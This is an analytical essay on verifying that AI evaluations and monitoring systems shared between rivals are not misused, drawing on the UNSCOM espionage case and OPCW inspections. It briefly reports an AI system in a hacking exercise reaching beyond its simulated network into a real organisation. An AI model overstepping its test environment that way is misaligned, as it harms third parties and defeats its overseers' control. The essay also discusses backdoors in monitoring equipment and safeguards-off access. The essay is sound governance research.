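# How rivals could verify that shared AI testing and monitoring systems are not used for attack

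## What is shared, how it could be used to attack, and what would count as assurance

AI companies and governments run evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do or tends to do, to find out whether advanced models can do dangerous things, such as break into computer networks or help someone make a weapon. Companies also run monitoring infrastructure, which is the logs, sensors, software and chip features that record how people use AI models and the computers they run on. Rivals have reasons to share some of these tests and systems. A dangerous model built in one country can do harm in another, and other countries have little reason to trust a test result they can't check. But the same tests and systems can also help an attacker. Companies or states that distrust each other need a way to share them and still know that nobody has repurposed them, that is, used a testing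 or monitoring system, its contents or its data to attack, spy on or disable someone.

Some sharing already happens, mostly among allies. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, cite joint testing by the American and British AI safety institutes, and a pilot exercise in which an international network of such institutes used British and Singaporean test software. Others have proposed going further. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report with one Chinese and one British-based co-lead, calls on countries to coordinate both their evaluations and the verification of safety commitments, though it doesn't cover military uses of AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists the authenticity of evaluations as one of three goals that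 distrustful states might want to verify. But an authentic evaluation can still be dangerous to share, because a hacking test that accurately measures a model's ability may also give every participant a set of working attacks.

### The systems at issue

The simplest shared system is the test suite, a collection of tasks with software that runs a model on them and scores the results. To test hacking ability, evaluators also use cyber ranges, simulated computer networks where people or models practise attacks while others measure how far they get. Some hacking tests contain zero-days, software flaws unknown to those who could fix them.

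A model's test score depends heavily on elicitation, the techniques a tester uses to get the strongest performance out of the model. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an older example. In a published test, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of one class of software flaw. Another team then built better tools around the same model, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. An attacker who already has a model could gain as much from such a method as from a better model.

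Evaluators may also want safeguards-off access, which means permission to use a model without the filters and refusals that ordinary users meet. Barnett and Thiergart argue that a test for misuse is informative only if the testers are better than real attackers at finding dangerous abilities. The testers therefore need something attackers lack, such as a model without safety training or the right to train it further in a dangerous skill. This arrangement depends on keeping the model secure, because a thief who takes it gets the testers' advantage too. In 2024 Barnett and Thiergart judged AI companies far from able to keep out a determined state. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with nearly the access of an employee, raises a similar concern because that person could leak what they have access to.

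The remaining systems are for monitoring, not testing. Usage logs can record who asked a model to do what. Sensors and chip features can record how much computing a data centre does, and researchers have proposed using them to check compliance with agreements on AI development. Some proposals rely on attestation, in which hardware produces a signed statement of what software it is running. A related technology is the secure enclave, a protected part of a processor whose contents are meant to stay hidden even from the machine's owner.

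### Five routes from testing to attack

1. Someone reuses the contents of a test. A participant in a joint hacking evaluation copies the zero-days in it and uses them against a third country's ministries.
2. Someone reuses privileged access to a model. A visiting evaluator runs the agreed tests in the morning and in the afternoon sets the same unguarded model to look for weaknesses in a power company's network.
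3. Someone uses monitoring data for spying or targeting. Sensors that confirm a limit on computing also show where a rival's chips are and when they are busiest, which is useful to anyone planning sabotage.
4. Someone hides a backdoor or an off-switch in shared equipment. The supplier of a monitoring device keeps a secret way to halt the host's computers in a crisis.
5. A test launches an attack that nobody intended. An AI system working through a hacking exercise reaches beyond the simulated network and breaks into a real organisation, as happened in 2026.

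These five routes to attack leave very different traces. Copying a test file leaves the original in place, so the theft may go unnoticed until someone recognises the file's contents in an attack. Model access is easier to trace while the model stays on its owner's machines, because the owner can log every request, but the owner can no longer do so once the evaluator holds a copy. A backdoor can sit unused for years. Good faith among the participants would be enough to rule out four of the five routes, but it can't prevent an attack that no participant chose to make.

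### What rivals could share most easily

Rivals have cooperated on dangerous technology before when it suited both. According to Bucknall and colleagues at Oxford, RAND and elsewhere, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation, in the early 1960s. The early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the two countries developed and tested seismic methods for checking a treaty limit on nuclear tests while they continued to compete in nuclear weapons. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) offers this experiment as a model for AI.

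Bucknall and colleagues name four risks of such cooperation on AI safety. It could advance dangerous AI abilities everywhere. It could help a rival catch up or pull ahead. It could expose secrets about other sensitive technology, as when a study of AI-assisted attacks on a country's digital infrastructure requires detailed knowledge of that infrastructure. And it could give a motivated participant a chance to do harm by planting a backdoor or misusing what others have shared. They then assess four areas of work against these risks, as summarized below.

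| Area of work | Advances AI abilities everywhere | Helps a rival in particular | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opening to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research on verification | Unlikely when it confirms known properties | Avoidable if all parties already know the facts to be confirmed | Possible: chip designs, data-centre security | Hidden flaws that let a cheat appear compliant |
| Shared protocols | Little, since they write down existing knowledge | Minimal where the knowledge is already common | Avoidable by leaving out sensitive topics | No direct access to AI systems, though states may bend standards to their own interest |
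| Infrastructure | Possible, but perhaps a small addition | Possible, but harder to conceal on a shared system | Depends on links to national systems | High: many uses, and open to tampering |
| Evaluations | Unlikely directly; a test can become a target | Elicitation methods, and a yardstick for building dangerous abilities | Depends on the subject: hacking yes, biased answers no | Low for joint question sets, higher for joint testing |

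Verification research is relatively easy to share safely because confirming a claim requires less information than discovering a fact. For example, a company can say whether it trained a model on a particular dataset that both parties already have, without disclosing the rest of its training data, which is secret. The Open Skies Treaty worked similarly. Members flew unarmed surveillance flights over one another's territory, but only with certified sensors whose resolution was fixed in advance, and the country being overflown could inspect the aircraft before take-off. Shared protocols, such as common definitions of an AI incident or standards for protecting model files, are even easier to share because they mostly record, in agreed terms, what the parties already know.

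Shared infrastructure and evaluations are harder cases. Computing power lent for safety research can equally be used to train a harmful model. A joint test may give each partner privileged access to the other's models and test systems, which it could use to compromise them. Elicitation methods are especially difficult because techniques that draw out a model's best performance in a test may also improve its performance in use.

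Bucknall and colleagues argue that so much AI software and hardware is already available, and the stock is growing so fast, that a shared tool may add very little to what a rival could do without it. They also think that general test frameworks, such as Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, probably reveal no sensitive national information. These arguments are persuasive for ordinary test software but much weaker for a zero-day or an unpublished elicitation method, which testers value because others do not have it. They also do not apply to tampering, because even a widely available tool can contain a backdoor.

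The ranking needs some care when the concern is attack. Verification research ranks well largely because of two of the four risks, which concern who gets ahead in AI. It does less well on the other two. Inspectors in a data centre could learn about the installed hardware and its vulnerabilities, and a participant could build in what the paper calls "verification backdoors", flaws that let it feign compliance. The paper proposes developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to find defects. Shared protocols keep their advantage on all four risks. The paper's risk of harm also assumes a motivated actor, so an accidental attack from a test does not clearly fit the scheme. These points don't make the ranking wrong, but it is a reasoned judgement from early 2025 that isn't based on trials, and the paper says that its list of risks may be incomplete and that rivals need not avoid the harder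 areas.

### Why a defensive purpose is hard to prove

Suppose a state wants to convince a rival that its cyber range only trains defenders. Good evidence would be the range's records of which networks it imitates, which attacks the defenders missed, and which tools they had. But a rival who reads those records knows where the state is weak, so giving the rival full access would prove the state's claim but also harm the state.

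Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, built a formal model of this problem for weapons. One side, the host, might secretly arm; the other, the inspector, might offer concessions in return for restraint. (Host and inspector are the usual words for the party whose site or system is examined and the party that examines it.) The host keeps to a deal only if cheating does not pay, and the condition is

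δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

The right-hand side is the host's temptation to cheat. Cheating reduces the host's payoff by k and succeeds with probability λ in a given period. Success is worth W to the host, compared with the V it would get under punishment. The left-hand side is what the host stands to lose by cheating. It multiplies S, the gain from the deal over what the two sides would get under punishment, by the chance that cheating comes to light. Successful cheating comes to light because the other side soon learns of new weapons, and monitoring detects a failed attempt with probability τ. The factor δ discounts the future. Better monitoring raises τ and makes honesty more attractive, so every deal has a minimum level of openness below which the host would cheat.

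There is also a maximum τ that the host will accept. As τ rises, the inspector learns more about the host that would help in a conflict, so the inspector's expected gain from attacking rises too. At some point the inspector would rather attack than keep the deal, and a host who foresees this refuses to open up that far. An agreement with inspections is possible only if the minimum τ is below this maximum.

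In the model, if inspection revealed only whether the host was cheating, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat and even if monitoring were imperfect. On this account, agreements fail because inspectors also learn other things about the host, not because of distrust alone.

The historical cases fit the model reasonably well. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections because battleships take years to build in plain view. They failed to limit armies and air forces, which would have required inspections, and Britain feared that inspectors would find its stocks of war material dangerously low. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections at nearly any Soviet missile site, then concluded that it could not accept the same inspections at home. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles succeeded with narrower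 monitoring. Coe and Vaynman describe a sensor at a single factory that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing technical details of the permitted ones.

Arms controllers call such a device an information barrier. It measures something secret and shows the inspector only an agreed answer, such as yes or no. Managed access uses rules instead of equipment for the same purpose, letting a host shield unrelated secrets while still answering the inspector's question. A neutral third party could in principle do this too, by reporting only whether a side has complied. Both sides would have to believe that the third party is impartial and that the other side's spies have not infiltrated it. American intelligence reportedly did infiltrate the United Nations inspections in Iraq.

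Coe and Vaynman state that the arms races they study make up almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. That figure measures how large the races were, but it doesn't show how much of the spending a better inspection method would have prevented, and there are too few episodes to rule out other explanations. The mechanism is still hard to dispute, and some features of AI testing make it worse.

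Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, sorted 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, and by how widely the technology is used across the armed forces and the economy. The second property matters because inspecting a widespread technology exposes much unrelated information. Nuclear plants are hard to tell apart by purpose, since the same equipment can make reactor fuel or bomb material, but they are separate from the rest of a country's military power, and states have accepted intrusive inspection of them. Cyber weapons are both hard to distinguish from civilian technology and widespread, which puts them in what Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone", along with drones and modern space technology. For example, a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also dock to wreck it, and a photograph of the spacecraft can't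 show which is intended. States have reached almost no agreements on technologies in the dead zone, and the one exception, the treaty banning biological weapons, has serious verification problems.

AI models probably belong in the same category. In *The GPT Dilemma*, Hickey (2024) points out that a general-purpose model is easy to move from civilian to military work. For example, a model that answers customers' questions can be turned to intelligence analysis. He finds the two uses relatively hard to tell apart overall, though the difficulty varies considerably across a model's development. He thinks computing power is the most promising of a model's inputs for finding a difference. A hacking evaluation is even harder to tell apart from military use, because it measures the skills an attacker would use, and the same run of the same model could be a test or a rehearsal for an attack.

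But a shared test needs far less verification than a treaty that bans a class of weapon. Rivals could settle for a claim such as "this model ran only these tasks, on this machine, and no copy left the room", without establishing that a cyber range, a model or a whole national programme is defensive. Such a claim is about events, which can leave records, but it leaves much unproved, including what the participants learned and what they do next.

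### Five questions to ask of any assurance

1. What exactly is claimed? "This system is for defence" describes an intention, which no instrument measures. "This model ran only the agreed tasks" describes something that happened. The narrower claim is easier to support, and it says nothing about a second copy of the model in another building.

2. What evidence supports it? It may be a promise, a log, a seal on a cabinet, an inspector's visit or a signed statement from a chip. Much depends on who produced the evidence and whether that party could have forged it. A usage log kept only by the suspected party is close to a promise.

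3. Who can check it? Open-source verification tools let anyone look for a backdoor. Nobody can publish a zero-day or a safeguards-off model on the same terms, so there the checking falls to a few people, and their employers and loyalties become part of the evidence.

4. How soon would misuse show? The naval powers could rely on spies and newspapers because a forbidden battleship would betray itself years before it fought. Copying a test file may take seconds. Evidence that turns up after an attack can help to assign blame, which may deter the next attempt, but it arrives too late for the first victim.

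5. What does the check itself give away? The sensor of 1987 disclosed one agreed fact about each missile that left the factory. An inspector with a full copy of an AI company's usage logs would learn what its customers are working on, and perhaps which of their systems are still broken.

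## United Nations monitoring in Iraq: an inspection system used for espionage

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council passed resolution 687, which required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The resolution also created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy them, with the International Atomic Energy Agency handling the nuclear work. Inspectors could go anywhere in Iraq without notice. In January 1999 American officials admitted that US intelligence had kept some of the information from UNSCOM's eavesdropping. Two months later the Washington Post reported a separate spying operation, hidden in the radio equipment for UNSCOM's cameras, that UNSCOM's chairmen had not known about.

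### Cameras, relays and borrowed staff

Besides hunting for hidden weapons, UNSCOM monitored factories and laboratories to keep Iraq from secretly making more. UNSCOM's *Infrastructure and Operational Support* (1999) lists remote cameras and aircraft among the services this monitoring relied on heavily. Gellman (1999), who covered the affair for the Washington Post, dates the camera system to May 1993 and writes that it grew to cover more than 300 sites. Nextgov's *Iraq foils high-tech weapons inspections* (2000) reports only 30 cameras at seven sites, which may have been just part of the system.

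For three years the cameras recorded onto tape, and inspectors drove out from Baghdad to collect the tapes. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures by radio. Relay stations boosted the signal, and inspectors in Baghdad could see distant factories almost live.

American technicians built and maintained the relays. This was normal for UNSCOM, which relied mainly on staff whom governments lent and kept paying, as the United Nations (2000) later acknowledged. Scott Ritter, a former US Marine intelligence officer who became a chief inspector, explained in the Frontline television documentary *Spying on Saddam* (1999) that the UN employed nobody who could interpret UNSCOM's photographs from an American U-2 spy plane, so UNSCOM recruited people who did such work for governments.

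Inspectors had to sign a contract promising never to tell their governments what they found, according to *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say* (Lynch, 1999). In January 1999, a senior American official told reporters that Americans on the teams had worked only for UNSCOM, then added that they were of course debriefed afterwards. Those debriefings are hard to reconcile with the contract.

### The eavesdropping that UNSCOM asked for

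Iraq hid weapons from the start. In 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, defected and described a concealment effort much larger than UNSCOM had suspected. The security units that hid the weapons also guarded Saddam. They used the same encrypted radio frequencies for both jobs, so anyone who listened in to find weapons would also hear about his protection.

Lippman and Gellman (1999), in *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM*, reconstructed what followed from American and UN officials. Ritter proposed that inspectors carry commercial radio scanners, and Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who then chaired UNSCOM, approved the plan in 1996. The inspectors recorded Iraqi security traffic and sent the recordings to Britain, Israel and the United States for decoding. (Lippman and Gellman trace the scanners to a request Ritter made in Israel; Lynch's sources credit the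 United States.)

UNSCOM could not decode the recordings itself, so it depended on what foreign agencies chose to return. In September 1996 Ekeus sent the director of the CIA a memo about three collection missions that UNSCOM had run since January. He wrote that UNSCOM had been "denied access to the data collected by these missions" (quoted in Gellman, 6 January 1999).

In March 1998 the United States took over the operation. It replaced the portable scanners with automatic equipment that relayed intercepts to the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency. American officials said that UNSCOM's leaders had feared for the lives of any inspectors caught with scanners. Ritter said that the United States had pushed Britain and Israel out to get control of the intelligence.

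UNSCOM saw less after the change. Israel had supplied complete transcripts, whereas the NSA sent partial ones. Washington also allowed only two people at UNSCOM to see the material: Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who had succeeded Ekeus in 1997, and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer. American officials said they passed on everything relevant to UNSCOM's work, but UNSCOM could not verify this. At one point its officials grew so suspicious that the Americans arranged for them to visit NSA headquarters and look at the raw material. The visit was a real check, but the NSA, the agency under suspicion, chose what to show them.

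### The antennas in the camera relays

Gellman's report of 2 March 1999 drew on US government employees and documents describing the classified operation. According to these sources, the technicians who installed the camera relays were intelligence operatives who had hidden antennas in the stations to intercept microwave traffic between Iraqi commanders and their troops. UNSCOM had never asked for this interception. Military planners valued the traffic, but one UNSCOM inspector told Gellman that the inspectors had no interest in the troop rotations of an Iraqi army corps.

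According to an American official, the United States wanted access to Iraqi communications without depending on a multinational body that might stop operating. Officials had considered the risk that discovery would discredit international arms control, but thought discovery unlikely.

Several people noticed signs of the spying, but none of them could have established what was happening without American help. UNSCOM's director of operations, an American colonel, clashed repeatedly with the engineer in charge of the relays, who disclosed little about his maintenance trips. Washington eventually recalled the colonel. UNSCOM's technicians detected short bursts of radio transmission whenever a U-2 flew over, but could not identify the source. An Iranian agent in Baghdad also noticed encrypted transmissions and told Tehran that the Americans might be eavesdropping from UN headquarters there. Britain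 intercepted his message and in May 1997 asked the NSA for an explanation, but did not get one. Ritter says that when he took his suspicions about an American activity to Duelfer, Duelfer advised him to stop investigating or face trouble with the FBI.

Ekeus at first refused to believe the report. He told Gellman that the relays stood outdoors and that Iraqi counterintelligence agents "were dismantling these stations all the time", so they would have found anything that did not belong. This objection is serious because, if Gellman's sources were right, a hostile government with physical access and good reason to look had missed the antennas. By the time Frontline broadcast its film in late April, Ekeus was calling the operation "a fatal lack of judgment". Butler said only that it would have been wrong if it had happened.

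### What officials admitted and what they denied

American officials backed away from their denials gradually. On 6 January 1999 the State Department's spokesman, James Rubin, said that to his understanding the United States had never worked with anyone at UNSCOM to collect information "for the purpose of undermining the Iraqi regime". Lippman and Goshko (1999) pointed out in *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* that this wording did not rule out an operation that looked for weapons and also produced information useful to Washington. Butler denied that UNSCOM had spied for anyone.

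The next day American officials confirmed the scanner operation and the 1998 takeover. They also confirmed that the United States had kept material that might help it destabilise Saddam Hussein's government, though they said the material had been of little value. They still denied having placed agents on the teams. But the New York Times, as quoted in Solomon's *War and Forgetfulness*, reported that same day that US officials said American spies had worked undercover on the teams.

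Spokesmen for the CIA, the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department declined to repeat their categorical denials when Gellman interviewed them for his March report, but they did not confirm the antennas either. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* reported that a White House spokesman acknowledged that the United States had gathered intelligence but would not say whether it had kept UNSCOM in the dark. The scanner operation is therefore an admitted fact, while the evidence for the antennas is a detailed account from unnamed officials that the government chose not to deny.

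Some of the other sources had their own motives. Aides to Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, told Gellman in January that Annan had convincing evidence of American misuse. But Annan's spokesman said publicly that Annan had no evidence "of any kind" that UNSCOM had assisted US intelligence. Some of those aides acknowledged that Annan wanted to pressure Butler to resign. Ritter had left UNSCOM in anger the previous August, and the FBI was investigating his dealings with Israel.

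### The air strikes of December 1998

In December 1998 UNSCOM withdrew its staff, and American and British forces then bombed Iraq for four nights in Operation Desert Fox. Kozaryn (1998), writing for the Defense Department in *Four Nights; 100 Targets*, reported the American defence secretary's statement that the strikes had reduced Iraq's ability to deliver chemical and biological weapons. Arkin (1999), in *Desert Fox Delivery Precision Undermined Its Purpose*, found that only 13 of the 100 listed targets were connected with such weapons or with ballistic missiles. Another 35 belonged to Iraq's air defences, and 49 to the regime itself, including palaces, secret police and guard units.

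Arkin, a military analyst, had been in touch with almost a dozen officers and analysts who knew the planning. He wrote that the folders UNSCOM had compiled to inspect particular buildings became the basis for the folders that pilots and missile crews used to attack them. UNSCOM also had cameras at all the suspected missile plants on the list and had catalogued machinery there that Iraq could not replace.

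Hersh (1999) made the same charge about the intercepts in *Saddam's Best Friend*. He wrote that American technicians had found a pattern in Saddam's movements from his guards' communications, and that cruise missiles then destroyed two places Saddam visited. American officials conceded to Time magazine that the 1998 equipment had recorded details of possible bombing targets, but said this helped only incrementally because the United States was already spying on Iraq in many other ways.

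Ritter argued that bombs had hit the sleeping quarters of a guard commander at a barracks in Tikrit that nobody had known about before his team found it. Butler doubted this because he thought the Pentagon had too many sources to rely on any one of them, and that Ritter could not know which it had used. Butler was right that Ritter could not know, since satellites or defectors might have revealed the same barracks. Arkin's sources were closer to the planning, though he does not name them. UNSCOM's records probably helped the planners, but it is much less clear that the target list would have been different without them. Neither Arkin nor Gellman connects the relay antennas to any particular target.

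The charge about the folders is in some ways more worrying for anyone designing an inspection system, because it involves no hidden equipment. An honest inspector's notes on who works in which building are also useful for choosing bombing targets. UNSCOM guarded against that use largely by having its staff sign promises of secrecy, even though their own governments still paid them.

### Whether the inspectors needed to spy

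David Kay, who led early nuclear inspections, told Frontline that he would probably never have found anything without satellite photographs and other outside intelligence. He also called the arrangement "a bargain with the devil", because spies would sooner or later use the access for their own missions. The case for accepting outside intelligence is strong. An Israeli tip in 1995 led UNSCOM's divers to dozens of missile gyroscopes that Iraq had dumped in the Tigris. The scanner recordings were less useful, because decoding took too long for inspectors to act on an intercepted warning, but they showed how Iraq's concealment worked. This argument doesn't justify the relay antennas, because they collected traffic that UNSCOM had no use for.

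UNSCOM meanwhile did much of its job. In the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the panels* (1999), a panel of experts credited it with accounting for 817 of Iraq's 819 imported missiles with a banned range, and judged that most of Iraq's banned weapons programmes had been eliminated. A monitoring system can therefore perform its declared task well while someone uses it for espionage, so success at that task is weak evidence that no one is misusing the system.

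The secrecy also divided UNSCOM's members. *The Case of the Spies Without a Country* (Weiner, 1999) reported that only a handful of Americans, British, Australians and New Zealanders had full access to the 1998 eavesdropping system, which caused tension with Russia, China and France. UNSCOM never went back to Iraq. Kay blamed Iraqi obstruction for undermining it, and thought Ritter had hastened its end by talking about the spying. The order of events partly supports Kay, since Iraq shut the inspectors out after the December bombing and before the newspaper reports of January. But Iraq had accused the inspectors of spying for years, often to excuse its own obstruction, and the accusation was at least partly true. *Iraq arms teams were 'manipulated'* (BBC News, 2002) reported that Ekeus told Swedish radio in July 2002, while the UN was trying to get inspectors back in, that the United States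 and others had manipulated the missions and sought Saddam's whereabouts. Five weeks later Iraq's foreign minister wrote to the UN about the interview (the letter is reproduced in *Ekeus accuses the United States of spying on Iraq*, Scoop).

Rubin argued that Iraq set no precedent because other arms control arrangements are voluntary. That difference gives rivals considering shared AI tests more reason to take the case seriously, because they can refuse monitoring equipment, while Iraq, having lost a war, could not lawfully refuse UNSCOM's. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a willing partner refuses whenever it expects inspectors to learn too much.

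### What UNMOVIC changed

UNSCOM had legal authority over its monitoring system, but the United States built the relays, employed the technicians who opened them for maintenance and, from 1998, decoded the intercepts. It could therefore decide in practice what else the system would do. When the colonel in charge of operations quarrelled with the engineer, the United States could recall the colonel because he worked for it as well as for UNSCOM. An evaluator on loan from a government and embedded in an AI company would be in the same divided position.

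In December 1999 the Security Council passed resolution 1284, which replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission, or UNMOVIC. The expert panel had already recommended most of the safeguards. The Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Approves UNMOVIC Plan* describes the new rule on intelligence, and the United Nations' *UNMOVIC* covers staffing and funding. The last column below is an assessment of what a sceptical government could have confirmed for itself.

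| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC, or the panel's advice for it | What an outsider could confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Mainly on loan from governments, which paid them | Mostly UN employees, who may not take instructions from any government | Contracts and pay, but not private loyalties |
| Funding | Heavy reliance on help from governments | A small share of Iraq's oil revenue under the UN's oil-for-food programme | The source of the money |
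| Intelligence | Recordings went out to foreign agencies, which returned some of the results | Governments may supply intelligence but receive none | Very little, since the exchanges are secret |
| Equipment | American-built relays with American technicians | Advice to set specifications, buy independently and use qualified maintenance staff | Purchase records; a hidden part only by taking the equipment apart |

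The changes in staffing and funding removed one source of governments' leverage over inspectors. A government that no longer pays an inspector cannot recall him in the same way, and outsiders can see who pays him. But an inspector employed by the UN may still hope to return to a career at home, and his contract cannot show whether he is reporting to his government while he works for the UN.

The one-way rule was harder to verify. The plan allowed UNMOVIC to talk with intelligence agencies to clarify what they had supplied, but its questions would reveal information to them. For example, asking which floor of a building an agency meant would tell the agency which building UNMOVIC was interested in, and perhaps how much UNMOVIC already knew. Iraq could not listen to these conversations, and letting it listen would have warned it of the next inspection.

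The equipment was the only thing Iraq could, in principle, check for itself, because the cameras and relays stood on its territory. An information barrier would not have been enough, because it limits what a declared sensor reports and does not detect or block an undeclared antenna. Someone has to compare the whole device with an agreed design. Iraq had regularly taken UNSCOM's relays apart but, if Gellman's sources were right, did not find the antennas.

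## Chemical weapons laboratories kept for defence, and how they are inspected

The Security Council imposed inspectors on Iraq, but members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, accept them by choice, even in military laboratories that handle nerve agents. The treaty bans chemical weapons but lets each member make and keep small amounts of real agent, because armies need it to test gas masks, detectors and antidotes. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague checks that the amounts stay small and match what the member has declared. A cyber range that a state describes as defensive raises much the same question as these laboratories, which is whether it is used only for defence.

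### What a state may make and keep

Under the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. A state that held fifty tonnes of nerve agent to test masks would therefore be in breach, even if its scientists intended nothing else.

The strictest rules cover the chemicals listed in Schedule 1. UK government guidance on inspections (2016) explains that states have developed or used these chemicals as weapons and that they have little or no other use. Part VI of the treaty's Verification Annex allows them only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. A state may never hold more than one tonne in total, or acquire more than one tonne a year from production, imports and old weapons stocks combined. It may send them only to another member,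 which may not pass them on, and both must normally tell the OPCW 30 days before the transfer.

Most production has to take place at a "single small-scale facility". No reaction vessel there may exceed 100 litres, and the combined volume of all vessels larger than 5 litres may not exceed 500 litres. The production lines must not be set up to run continuously. Part VI makes smaller allowances for other sites. The American government's copy, US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Schedule 1 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*, gives the same figures.

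| Site | Permitted purposes | Limit on yearly production | Declaration and inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single small-scale facility | All four | The national ceiling of one tonne | Yes |
| One additional facility | Protective | 10 kg | Yes |
| Other facilities | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | Over 100 g and up to 10 kg each | Yes |
| Laboratories | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | Under 100 g each | No |

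Chemicals at the laboratories in the last row count towards the one-tonne national limit, but states don't have to declare these laboratories. The OPCW therefore can't confirm the national total exactly, though the undeclared amount is small by weight.

### How quantities serve as evidence of purpose

A state must describe a new small-scale facility to the OPCW at least 180 days before work begins, giving its location, a list of equipment and detailed diagrams. Planned changes need the same notice. Within 90 days after the end of each year, the state declares the facility's activities for that year. At least 90 days before each year begins, it declares what it expects to make there and why. These filings were still routine in 2026. The OPCW's *Status of Submission of Annual Declarations Regarding Projected Activities and Anticipated Production* (2025) covers the plans for 2026, and its *Submission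 of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) also covers past activities.

The yearly declaration gives, for each chemical, the amounts made, received, used, shipped and left in store. These figures have to add up:

stock at the end = stock at the start + made + received − used − shipped

If a laboratory starts the year with 2 kg of an agent, makes 3 kg, uses 1 kg in tests and ships 0.5 kg to another site, it should have 3.5 kg left. If inspectors find only 3 kg, the laboratory has to explain the difference. The amount used is the least reliable figure, because tests use up the agent and a dishonest laboratory could record a diverted kilogram as consumed. Undeclared production is harder to conceal, because the declaration also covers the listed ingredients that went into each agent.

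The vessel limits also help because inspectors can measure a vessel directly, whereas they rely on the host's records to check the one-tonne total. Checking the vessels is one purpose of the first visit.

A small stock of agent is good evidence that a state is not preparing to fight a war with gas. The United States and Russia each declared tens of thousands of tonnes when they joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and a state limited to one tonne cannot prepare for that kind of war. A small stock is much weaker evidence against a planned assassination, for which a tiny fraction of the allowance would be enough. Measuring the stock also doesn't reveal what the scientists learn, and a laboratory that tests which agents a mask can stop also finds out which ones get through.

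Part VI spells out the check on purpose most fully at the sites with the smaller allowances. At the single small-scale facility, inspectors verify the declared quantities and the one-tonne ceiling. At the other declared sites, they must also verify that the quantities match the needs of the stated purpose, that the site makes no undeclared Schedule 1 chemical, and that nobody diverts these chemicals to another use.

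### An inspection from notice to report

Before a routine visit to a laboratory that makes a few kilograms of chemical agent a year to test protective clothing, the OPCW gives the state at least 24 hours' notice, naming the site and every inspector. The state has one hour to acknowledge the notice. When the inspectors arrive, the state's officials may examine their equipment, which the OPCW keeps in its own custody, protects against alteration and supplies with documents and devices that authenticate it. The state can turn away anything that doesn't match the approved description and can have any instrument that inspectors install on its territory tested in front of its own representatives.

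These rules address the weakness of the American-built camera relays in Iraq, but they depend on the host having people skilled enough to recognise a part that shouldn't be there.

The state must help the inspectors reach the laboratory within 12 hours of landing, and the staff may brief them for no more than three hours. The inspectors then choose what to examine, within the limits of a facility agreement negotiated in advance between the state and the OPCW. They can read records, interview staff and ask for samples, but they may not operate the laboratory's equipment. The state's officials can watch everything. If they object to an interview question as irrelevant and the head of the inspection team disagrees, the team submits the question to the state in writing and can record any refusal to answer in its report.

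Laboratory staff normally take the photographs and samples while inspectors look on. Each side keeps a copy of every photograph, and the host may keep part of every sample. Analysis happens on site where possible. If a sample has to leave the site, at least two laboratories chosen by the OPCW must analyse it, so neither the host nor a single outside laboratory controls the result.

Within 24 hours of finishing the inspection, the team gives the host its preliminary findings and a list of everything it is taking away. The final report follows within 10 days and may contain only facts relevant to compliance. The host can attach comments before the report goes to the OPCW's Director-General, who must receive it within 30 days of the inspection. If doubts remain, the Director-General asks the state to clarify and, if that fails, informs the Executive Council, a body of member governments. The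 OPCW's *Revised Templates for Preliminary Findings and Final Inspection Reports* (2016) include a confidentiality marking with four levels, from unclassified to highly protected.

Other governments routinely receive each member's declarations, but the inspection report stays confidential. A rival therefore learns what the laboratory claims to hold, but has to trust the OPCW that inspectors found nothing to contradict the claim.

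### Managed access and confidentiality

Routine inspections cover only declared sites. If one member state suspects another of a breach elsewhere, it can request a challenge inspection, and the accused state may learn the location only 12 hours before the inspectors arrive in the country. The site might be an aircraft factory or an intelligence office with secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, so the treaty provides for managed access.

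The host may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit the inspectors to a share of the buildings, which they pick at random. It may also restrict chemical analysis to checking whether listed chemicals or their breakdown products are present, which turns the analysis into an information barrier. In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that anything it shields is unrelated to the suspicion, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway. The inspectors' report assesses how well they could do their job with the access they got, so hiding too much counts against the host.

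This is a sensible bargain, but governments have hardly tested it. No member requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years. The timetable also helps a state that is cheating, because up to 108 hours can pass between the team's arrival in the country and its entry to the site. In the meantime, the inspectors may log and search departing vehicles, but not people or their private cars. This gap is tolerable when the evidence is a production line that leaves chemical residues, but it would be serious if the evidence were small enough to carry out in a pocket.

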